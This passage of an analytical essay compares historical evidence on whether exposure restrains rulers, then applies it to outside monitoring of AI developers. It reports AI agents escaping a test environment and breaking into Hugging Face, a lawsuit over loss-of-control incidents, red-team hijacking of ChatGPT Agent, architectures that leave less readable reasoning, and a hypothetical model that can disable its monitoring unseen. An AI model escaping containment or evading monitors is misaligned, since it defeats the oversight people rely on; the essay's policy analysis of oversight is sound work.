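| Reports on the killing of Jews, 1942–44 | Couriers, escaped prisoners, foreign press | Mass murder | Governments already at war with Germany | Killing continued; Hungary halted deportations after appeals and bombing |
| Poland, 1980–89 | Legal union for 16 months; underground press and foreign radio until 1989 | Strike demands, police violence | Strikers, foreign creditors | A legal union in 1980, talks in 1989 |
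| East Germany, to 1989 | Western broadcasts, throughout | A falsified election, the exodus | Nobody until the crowds of 1989 | Government fell once Soviet backing had gone |
| Peru, 1990–2000 | A few newspapers throughout; one cable channel from 1999 | Forged signatures, filmed bribery | Congress, protesters | The president fell |
| Russian companies, 1999–2002 | Foreign newspapers, throughout | Cheating of shareholders | Investors, regulators | Some companies backed down |
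| Russian state, since 2003 | Foreign press; exiled newsrooms, mainly since 2022 | Tax fraud, a death in custody | Foreign governments | Penalties for individuals only |
| South Africa, 2009–18 | Press, courts and unions, throughout | The Guptas' contracts | Ruling party, courts, banks | Zuma resigned; few people went to prison |
| Hungary, 2010–26 | Independent news sites, throughout | A pardon, corruption | Voters, the EU | The president resigned; the government later lost an election |
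| Hong Kong, since 2020 | Main paper for a year, main independent unions for about 15 months; a few small outlets still | Complaints before a fire | Local officials, foreign governments | Arrests over the fire; security policy unchanged |
| American surveillance, 2007–15 | Free press throughout, but companies under gag orders | Secret orders, after a leak | Congress, courts, customers | One programme ended, another continued |
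| American AI developers, 2026 | Press and courts, so far | Officials' threats and emails | Courts | One ban struck down, another upheld |
| Chinese AI developers, 2025–26 | Foreign press with unnamed sources; downloaded models | Censorship, reported travel advice | Foreign customers | No known change |

### Whether the facts got out

Most of these rulers failed to keep their secrets. The main exception is Yahoo's court case, which gag orders hid for years in a country with a free press. Only a few people knew about the case, and all of them risked punishment if they spoke, whereas arrests in the street have far more witnesses.

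Governments that are dismantling a democracy usually attack the press. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings that V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, collects from thousands of country experts. It finds that government censorship of the media grew substantially worse in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025, more than for any other measure. Repression of civil society, which includes unions, worsened in 39 countries, and the fairness of elections and the legislature's ability to investigate the executive each worsened in 31. V-Dem also lists 44 countries that are now becoming less democratic (the matching total is a coincidence). Of these, 32 have increased media censorship and 30 have increased repression of civil society.

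Nord and colleagues write that freedom of expression is often the first "domino" to fall. Their figures don't establish this, because they show how many countries declined over ten years, not which institution declined first in each. The V-Dem Institute more cautiously calls freedom of expression the most common target of the past 25 years, ahead of the rule of law and checks on the executive. The order varies. Fujimori closed Peru's Congress five years before he took Channel 2 from its owner. In the United States, Congress's limits on the president declined more than any other part of democracy in 2025, losing a third of their value on V-Dem's scale.

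Reporters Without Borders, which ranks 180 countries and territories for press freedom, now puts 52.2 per cent of countries in its two worst categories, "difficult" and "very serious". In 2002 the figure was 13.7 per cent, according to World Media Group's *2026 RSF World Press Freedom Index* (2026). University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Reporters without borders* (2026) reports that the share of the world's people living where press freedom is "good" fell from 20 per cent to under 1 per cent over the same period. The organisation changed its method in 2022, so these comparisons are approximate. The index's legal score fell furthest in the past year. ReliefWeb's *2026 RSF Index* (2026) links the longer decline to restrictive laws, particularly on national security. Hong Kong also used national security law to close its largest critical newspaper.

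The International Trade Union Confederation publishes the closest equivalent for unions, an index that rates 151 countries on 97 indicators drawn from international labour standards. Half of all countries arrest or detain workers for union activity, and 72 per cent deny workers access to justice, according to Education International's *Global Rights Index* (2026). The United States received a 4, meaning "systematic violations of rights", its worst rating since the index began (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The American Dream, on a Watchlist* (2026)). The confederation campaigns for the unions whose treatment it rates, so it has an interest in drawing attention to violations.

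Neither index covers whether anybody acts on what reporters and unions find. The best evidence on that comes from research on human rights.

### Whether exposure changed conduct

Where exposure worked, the people exposed usually needed something that someone else could refuse them. Russian companies needed foreign capital, and Zuma needed his party's support. Orbán's Hungary is an exception, because the European Union withheld billions of euros that he wanted and he still kept control of the state until voters removed him.

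Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), tested whether governments behave better after public criticism, using 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She counted three sources of criticism: Amnesty International, the magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. In simplified form, her model was

abuse this year = *a* × abuse in earlier years + *b* × sources of criticism last year + other factors

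where the other factors include wealth, population, war and democracy. If criticism works, *b* should be negative.

For political terror, which covers killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, *b* was 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 8. For violations of political rights, such as rigged elections, it was −0.019 on a scale from 0 to 6. Neither estimate is reliably different from zero. When Hafner-Burton examined each form of terror separately, torture rose by 0.047 points and disappearances by 0.029 on scales from 0 to 2, both statistically significant increases. A government that went from no criticism to criticism from all three sources would therefore score about 0.14 points higher on torture the next year.

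She concludes that criticised governments often improve political rights while continuing or increasing terror, but the improvement is statistically significant only in some of her additional tests. In one of them, violations of political rights were 0.07 points lower three years after the criticism.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the difference. A government may be able to pass an election law but unable to control its police or local militias. It may also use violence to cancel out a reform it made for foreign audiences. Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler from 1993 to 1998, held local elections while his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting.

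Critics may also choose governments that are about to become more violent. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this by using facts that predict criticism but should not affect repression directly, such as how often a country misses votes at the United Nations. For terror, those facts predicted criticism too weakly to show whether this was happening. She also accepts that criticised governments might have used more terror without the criticism.

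Murdie and Davis, in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), asked whether criticism works better when combined with other pressure. They used Reuters reports to track criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations, across about 130 countries from 1992 to 2004. According to their summary for OpenGlobalRights, also titled *Shaming and blaming*, criticism by these organisations alone brought no improvement. Governments did reduce killing, torture and similar abuses when the country also had many human rights groups inside it, or when foreign governments, international bodies or prominent individuals joined in. The effect was strongest when both conditions held.

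Pressure from abroad mattered more than groups at home, and could work without them. This supports the view that exposure works only if somebody can penalise those exposed, but suggests that this need not be a domestic organisation. However, the domestic groups in the study were human rights organisations, few of which could stop a country's trains or close its shipyards. Foreign governments may also prefer to join campaigns that already look likely to succeed.

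Foreign pressure can also backfire. Public Seminar argues that criticism from abroad often provokes resistance and sometimes more abuse. It reports that when the American senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside China's embassy in Washington after a Chinese dissident, some people in China responded by suggesting "Snowden Street" for the American embassy's address in Beijing. Snyder (2019) considers the research mixed overall and the causes hard to separate.

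All of these studies look at governments that had already committed abuses, so they miss any government that held back because it expected exposure. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* tests for this effect by measuring monitoring, meaning how much information about human rights is available in a country and how many people produce it, from 1976 to 2017. Criticism itself had no effect, much as Hafner-Burton had found for terror overall. But more monitoring reduced the chance of new abuses by 30 per cent in many countries, and torture was about 60 per cent less common where monitoring was near its highest than where it was near its lowest.

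The two results are consistent, because a government that tortures prisoners despite monitors has already decided that it can bear the criticism, so the criticism changes little. Mexico's government faced this decision in 1994, when its army had surrounded the Zapatista rebels. It chose to negotiate, and the study attributes this to the foreign journalists and campaigners who were watching. However, governments that tolerate monitors may also be less inclined to torture, in which case the monitors are only partly responsible for their restraint.

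### What organised workers add

Poland's record suggests that an independent union helps people win concessions, but East Germany's government fell without one. Research on protest movements also supports the view that organised labour helps but isn't essential.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded in 53 per cent of cases, about twice the rate of the violent ones. The book attributes this largely to nonviolent campaigns drawing more, and more varied, participants, which makes it harder for a ruler to keep the loyalty of soldiers, officials and businesses. Strikes are a main method of such campaigns, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of unions.

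Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, come closer to doing so. They recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world over the same period and whether the country then became more democratic. Democracy was more likely to follow movements led by industrial workers or the urban middle class than movements led by peasants or soldiers, and the result was more robust for workers. But workers can form a movement without a union, as the East Berlin builders did in 1953. Countries with many factories also differ from farming countries in other ways that affect their politics.

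Both studies cover only movements that had already grown large, so they leave out unions that dissolved before they could call a strike, such as Hong Kong's main federation. They are therefore better evidence of what organised workers can do once they mobilise than of how often governments let them mobilise.

### Whether people look for the news

Exposure also requires an audience, and a censored public may not look for uncensored news even when it becomes available. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, an experiment with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. It began in 2015 and lasted 18 months:

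1. They gave a randomly chosen group of students free software for reaching websites that the Chinese government blocks.
2. They encouraged some of this group to read foreign news by sending newsletters and paying for correct answers to quizzes about blocked articles. The encouragement lasted four months.
3. They compared these students with others who had received no software, using surveys and records of what the software's users browsed.

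Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. The students who had received encouragement kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned more about events the government had censored, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about the economy and were more likely to plan to leave China. When the free access ended, almost a quarter of them paid to keep it.

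Because Chen and Yang assigned the software at random, the students' existing opinions cannot explain these differences. The experiment helps explain why West German television had so little political effect in quiet times. It also suggests that indifference to news can be a habit that a few months of practice will change. But these were elite students, and the experiment mostly changed their knowledge, opinions and plans. They told their roommates some of what they learned, but too little for the news to spread far by itself.

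Another experiment found that knowing others will protest can also discourage people from joining. Before a 2016 march in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked university students how many of their fellow students would go, then told a random group how many actually planned to. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march, apparently because they felt less needed. The march was legal and fairly safe, so the result may not apply where a large crowd is protesters' main protection against being shot.

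### Which patterns survive the objections

People remember the leaks that brought down a president better than the ones that came to nothing. The video of Montesinos bribing a congressman is famous, but few people outside Peru have heard of the videos that armed men took from a columnist four months earlier. Campaigners also have a reason to emphasise success. Greenberg (2018) notes in *Is Talk Cheap?* that Human Rights Watch has treated media attention as a measure of its own success, whatever happened to the people it was trying to help. In *Seeing Double*, Hafner-Burton and Ron (2009) contrast many optimistic case studies of human rights with more sceptical statistical work. Successful deterrence leaves no scandal to remember, which creates a bias in the other direction.

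It is also hard to tell whether a free press weakens a ruler or a weak ruler tolerates a free press. Fujimori was already unpopular when the tape appeared, and Poland's government was short of money when it agreed to talk. The most useful studies avoid this problem by relying on something the ruler's strength could not have influenced, such as sunspots in wartime Italy, the hills around Dresden or the shares that Bill Browder's fund already owned. Even these studies mostly measure effects on resistance, opinion or companies, and none shows a government giving up power because of what people read or heard.

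The indices have a different weakness because they rest largely on judgement. V-Dem's experts have classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning its multiparty elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. A month after V-Dem published its 2026 report, the opposition won in a landslide. The label may still have been right, since an opposition can win an unfair election, but it was a poor guide to whether voters could remove the government. Experts also depend on published information. If Amnesty investigates a country more closely, the State Department reports used for Hafner-Burton's figures may record more torture there even if the amount has not changed.

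Many of the apparent successes also came during a crisis. The Allies were bombing Budapest when Horthy stopped the deportations, and Hungary's economy had barely grown for three years when Orbán lost. A crisis may make exposure more powerful, because people who are already suffering want to know who is responsible, but we cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effect of the crisis in these cases.

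These objections largely refute the claim that rulers always attack the press first. People also don't need an independent union to resist a government, since East Germans did so without one. Unions probably still help, although nobody has measured by how much. There is much stronger evidence that publicity alone seldom restrains a determined government. Hafner-Burton found that publicity brought no general reduction in terror across 145 countries. If people mainly remember successes, the true record is probably worse than the table suggests.

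The evidence also supports the idea that exposure works better when the person exposed depends on someone who is free to punish him. Murdie and Davis found something similar for governments under foreign pressure. The study of Russian companies comes closest to showing cause and effect, but it covers only one country, at a time when its businesses badly needed foreign money.

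## What the evidence implies for monitoring AI developers

AI developers need investors, customers, skilled staff and the goodwill of governments. Many people in these groups could punish a developer for misconduct if they knew about it. They might learn of it from the developer's employees, evaluators it lets in, foreign regulators and testers, or physical traces such as a data centre's power supply. A government that wanted a company to hide something would need a different method to block each of these sources.

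### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, developers had final approval over most of what outside evaluators published about unreleased models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators needed its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it decided which of their findings to include in its own reports.

Demands for more independence grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information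 from their report. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but admitted that their worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

In September Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its staff and systems. He said they should publish their main findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the plan. But sources told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication, because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

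Anthropic's final terms for METR were much more generous, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
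| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's tests of their behaviour | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

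METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, which is a narrower task than METR had proposed. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that short projects without access to the company's internal messages are much less than Altman promised. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

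Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This stops Apollo from publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its staff know. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Evaluators, like the Hungarian newspapers that lived on state advertising, depend on something that those they monitor can take away. METR doesn't appear to be short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it can't do this work without access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR said it had let companies leave the project without anyone being told. It had also held back some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its assessment.

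Anthropic compared METR's staff to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. That agreement doesn't bind the US government, so officials who wanted to hide a result could order Anthropic to end METR's access or threaten METR, which is also American.

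### Employees who talk to evaluators

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns.

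The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a news story about its Astra model. Its investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher working on the METR investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access and opened a sensitive message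 by mistake.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Whichever is right, the dismissals could frighten other employees, because they don't know which conversation got Korbak fired when they decide whether to answer an evaluator's question. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help both an honest employee and a company with secrets to protect. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architecture.

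That exception could hide changes that make models harder to monitor. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. The dismissed researchers had been warning that new architectures might leave less of this reasoning in a form people can read. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may notice that the written reasoning has become shorter, but may not learn why or what the company plans to build next.

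Some British employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have contracts that forbid them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, drew attention to the clause in October. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that an executive then told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who left. Google also dropped the lifetime ban for new employees but did not change existing contracts. In May 2024, OpenAI had given up a similar ban and the power to take back former employees' stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

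### Whistleblower laws and official secrets

British law already voids any part of an employment contract that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a danger to health or safety, or another listed wrong. DeepMind's clause therefore can't lawfully stop a researcher from reporting such a danger through the proper route, but it may still deter people who can't afford to test this in court.

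California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered a wider group of workers. Employees not covered by SB 53 must rely on older laws that protect people who report law-breaking to a government agency. Neither SB 53 nor these older laws do much to help someone who goes to a newspaper.

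These protections become much weaker when the government wants the secret kept, so a researcher can have good legal protection against her employer but almost none against the state. In Britain, a disclosure isn't protected if making it is a crime, as it can be under the Official Secrets Act. American law protects employees of intelligence contractors who take classified concerns to approved recipients, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. It doesn't protect them if they tell a reporter, and a state attorney general isn't normally an approved recipient. The European Union's whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

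### Petitions, unions and automated research

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It asked neither company to slow down or give anything up, so the companies' support reveals little about how much power the staff have.

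Google employees won a more expensive concession in 2018, when their petition led the company to give up a Pentagon contract. But Google later lifted its restrictions on military AI and has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. A petition can change one decision, but it gives employees no agreement to enforce if managers later reverse it.

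A union might win such an agreement. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over military work. British law can force an employer to recognise a union and bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers it serves. A strike purely against a weapons contract might also not be legally protected as a trade dispute. A union could more safely demand written rules for talking to evaluators, and protection for members who follow those rules, because these are working conditions.

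Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks staff have influence partly because companies fear losing talented people. That influence may shrink as AI systems do more of the research. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers resign. If people do all the work and contribute equally, the company loses 20 per cent of its research. If AI agents do three-quarters of it without help, the company loses only 5 per cent. But if 20 people have to approve everything the agents do, and 15 of them resign, research could stop almost completely.

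Automation could therefore shift influence from most researchers to a few. The company could choose those few for their loyalty and pay them very well, and a government could insist on vetting them. Fewer people would also see what was going on. The agents' own records could make up for some of this loss, but the company would hold them. Even in an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to, METR had to ask for missing transcripts. Employees who want a lasting right to speak to outsiders have good reason to bargain for it while their employers still need so many of them.

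### British access and European powers

Voluntary testing is useful while it lasts, but the White House's request about UK AISI showed how easily a government can interrupt it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI's testers could take control about half the time by combining these flaws with another attack.

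Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, test the model directly or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine for breaking the rules or refusing access is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk up to €600 million. In October the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act was sufficient to deal with the risk of uncontrolled AI systems, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

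The Act has large gaps, though. It excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and mostly doesn't cover research on models not yet on the European market. A company could also withdraw from Europe, or an American order could forbid it to do what the Commission demanded. European officials also have to be willing to use their powers. The Commission released money to Hungary just when it needed Orbán's cooperation, and an American president could similarly offer concessions on trade or defence if Europe stopped asking about a particular model.

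### Satellites, electricity and chips

Observers can gather some evidence without permission to enter a data centre. Satellite images show new data centres, their cooling equipment and their connections to the power grid. Planning documents often give the expected electricity supply, from which observers can estimate how much computing a site could do.

Suppose a site has 70 megawatts for its computers and cooling, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The site can then run about 50,000 chips. If each chip could in theory perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, 90 days of training would use about

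50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the site could produce a model that falls under it. But the same chips might be used for those 90 days to answer customers' questions. Satellite images can't show which use the chips were put to, or whether a model failed a safety test.

Sales and customs records can show who bought chips, though buyers can resell or smuggle them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check how a company had used the chips. These snapshots would reveal far more than a photograph, but chip makers would have to build in the feature and developers would have to give inspectors access to the chips.

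Governments can interfere with remote evidence too. The licences of American satellite companies let officials restrict what the companies collect and sell. But foreign companies also sell images, so a large data centre would be hard to hide completely. Remote evidence is therefore useful for detecting a secret project or checking a promise to stop building, but it is little help when a known company conceals what its model can do.

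### Terms that would be harder to break

South African editors protected the Gupta emails by sending a copy abroad, and monitors in several countries might protect AI safety findings in the same way. The protection is weaker if the monitors all rely on one developer for access. Suppose a government has a 30 per cent chance of silencing any one of three monitors. If it has to deal with each separately, its chance of silencing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If a single successful order to the developer would silence all three, the chance is still 30 per cent.

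Most evaluators are now closer to the second case. A foreign monitor would be more independent if evaluators routinely sent it copies of test results as they produced them. If they were later ordered to stop, the monitor would still have the results it had already received. The copies need not include the model's weights, which would be much more valuable to a thief than the test results.

Evaluators also need their rights in writing before a crisis. After the Hugging Face attack, METR had to negotiate its access while it investigated. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators bargaining for small improvements to access that Altman had already promised publicly. A written agreement could set out which records evaluators receive within days of an incident, and require the company to announce any early end to their access. The agreement would restrain a company that regretted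 its promise, but a law could override it.

The right to publish without approval has the same limit. Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes, an improvement on the 2025 arrangements, but it can't promise that a government won't impose one. Only a court, or a monitor outside that government's reach, can protect publication against the state. METR can at least show readers when a company has removed something. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discloses that METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report.

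If evaluators published reports on fixed dates, readers would more easily notice when one was missing. In METR's pilot project, a company could drop out without readers ever learning that it had taken part. If METR named the participants at the start, any company that dropped out would have to explain why. Even a visible gap can be hard to interpret, as warrant canaries showed. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but evaluators can have technical reasons for declining. Each report could answer a standard question about whether anyone had restricted the evaluator's access or what it could write since the last report. A gag order might forbid a truthful answer, and no court has decided whether an evaluator could then leave the question blank.

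None of this penalises anybody unless an authority acts on the reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November over the escape of its agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that his complaint alleges OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. Part of the difference may come from how each side counts an incident, and no court has tested the claim. But if the claim is right, an official with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

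OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. An order to change how it tests models, or to hand over profits, could cost it far more.

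The number of authorities that can act also matters. Wiblin criticises a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated, under which only the commerce secretary could ask a court to stop dangerous training, and only one court in Washington could grant the request. Any order would expire after 45 days. He accepts that Anthropic has good reason to fear giving officials in the Trump administration wide discretion. But if the administration wanted to protect a dangerous project, the commerce secretary could do so by not going to court. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the parts that limit state laws. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases too, and relying on the court to stop any that are merely political.

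In October more than 400 scientists proposed an international body that would record every time a model escapes containment and eventually publish the details, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The register would make it easier to compare what companies tell different audiences. Governments would still have to decide who could punish a company that left something out.

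### An order to hide a test result

Suppose an American developer finds that an unreleased model can switch off the software that monitors it and leave no trace. Thirty employees and the six METR people in the building know. An intelligence agency wants to use this ability against foreign networks, so officials order the company to keep the finding secret and leave it out of its next risk report.

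American officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, controls or paid for, so a private company's own test result is not automatically an official secret. It could become one if the test was part of a defence contract. Officials might instead use export controls to stop the company from telling foreigners, or hint that the company could lose contracts, which would be harder to challenge in court.

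If the result is not classified, a safety researcher can take it to California's attorney general, who can issue subpoenas and sue. If it is classified, she has to use an approved route, such as an inspector general. The inspector general might confirm that the officials acted improperly, but perhaps only a few members of Congress would find out. She could also give the story to a newspaper, and American courts would probably let the paper publish it. She would then risk prosecution, and investigators would soon find her because only 36 people know about the result.

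METR's staff may have the right to publish without an Anthropic-style veto, but not to break a secrecy order. Under such an order, they could still refuse to sign a misleading report or let the due date for their own report pass. Readers would then know that something was wrong, but not what. California's law lets developers redact their published safety documents for national security, but requires them to describe what they removed, as far as the security concern allows, and to keep the full text for five years. The description would give readers a similar clue, and an investigator could later recover what was removed, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

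The company would probably not offer the model to UK AISI, and British officials might mistake this for an ordinary delay. The European Commission would have little power over a model that was not on the European market. If the company was already selling a closely related model there, the Commission could demand its test records, and the company would have to choose between breaking European law and disobeying Washington. Satellites would detect no change in the data centre's electricity use.

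Another developer might offer the best chance of discovery. Competing models often gain similar abilities within months, so evaluators at a second company could find the same problem and publish it, unaware of the first case, before officials knew to silence them. This works only if more than one developer gives evaluators access and the government has not already told all of them to keep quiet.

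### Leaks, rivals and legitimate secrets

Companies have reason to worry that evaluators will expose their secrets. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's staff at Anthropic work on the company's laptops, so they have less need to store secrets elsewhere. Companies can also divide sensitive material among evaluators so that no one person can reveal a whole design. But each restriction makes it harder for an evaluator to notice a problem that involves several parts of the company.

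Foreign evaluators could pass secrets to their own governments or companies, or lose them to spies. This is a strong argument against sending model weights to many countries, but a weaker one against letting foreign evaluators test the model on the developer's premises or sending them a written result that doesn't explain how to build it. An allied government may also need the result to protect its own hospitals and power stations.

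A government can also have a good reason to delay publication. If a model finds a flaw in software that banks use, announcing the flaw before the banks can fix it would help criminals. Nobody should publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. But officials can usually withhold the details without hiding that a dangerous result exists, and they can set a date to review the secrecy. An independent judge with a security clearance could hear both sides and decide whether the reason still applies. An outside lawyer with full access to the evidence should argue for disclosure, to avoid the one-sidedness of Yahoo's case.

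Companies also differ from the governments in most of these cases. An employee can leave a company far more easily than a Pole could leave Poland in 1981, and a customer can buy from a competitor. Few rulers ever asked newspapers to look for their mistakes, but a developer may want outsiders to do so because it doesn't fully understand its own models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood staff to test how it monitors its agents, and in three weeks they found several new weaknesses, although OpenAI redacted some of their findings.

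These differences are good reasons to expect outside monitoring to work better on companies than it has in occupied countries. But they matter less once the state directs the developer. If the government is also the developer's largest customer, the developer may fear losing government contracts more than losing all its other customers. Resignations would also remove the people most likely to object.
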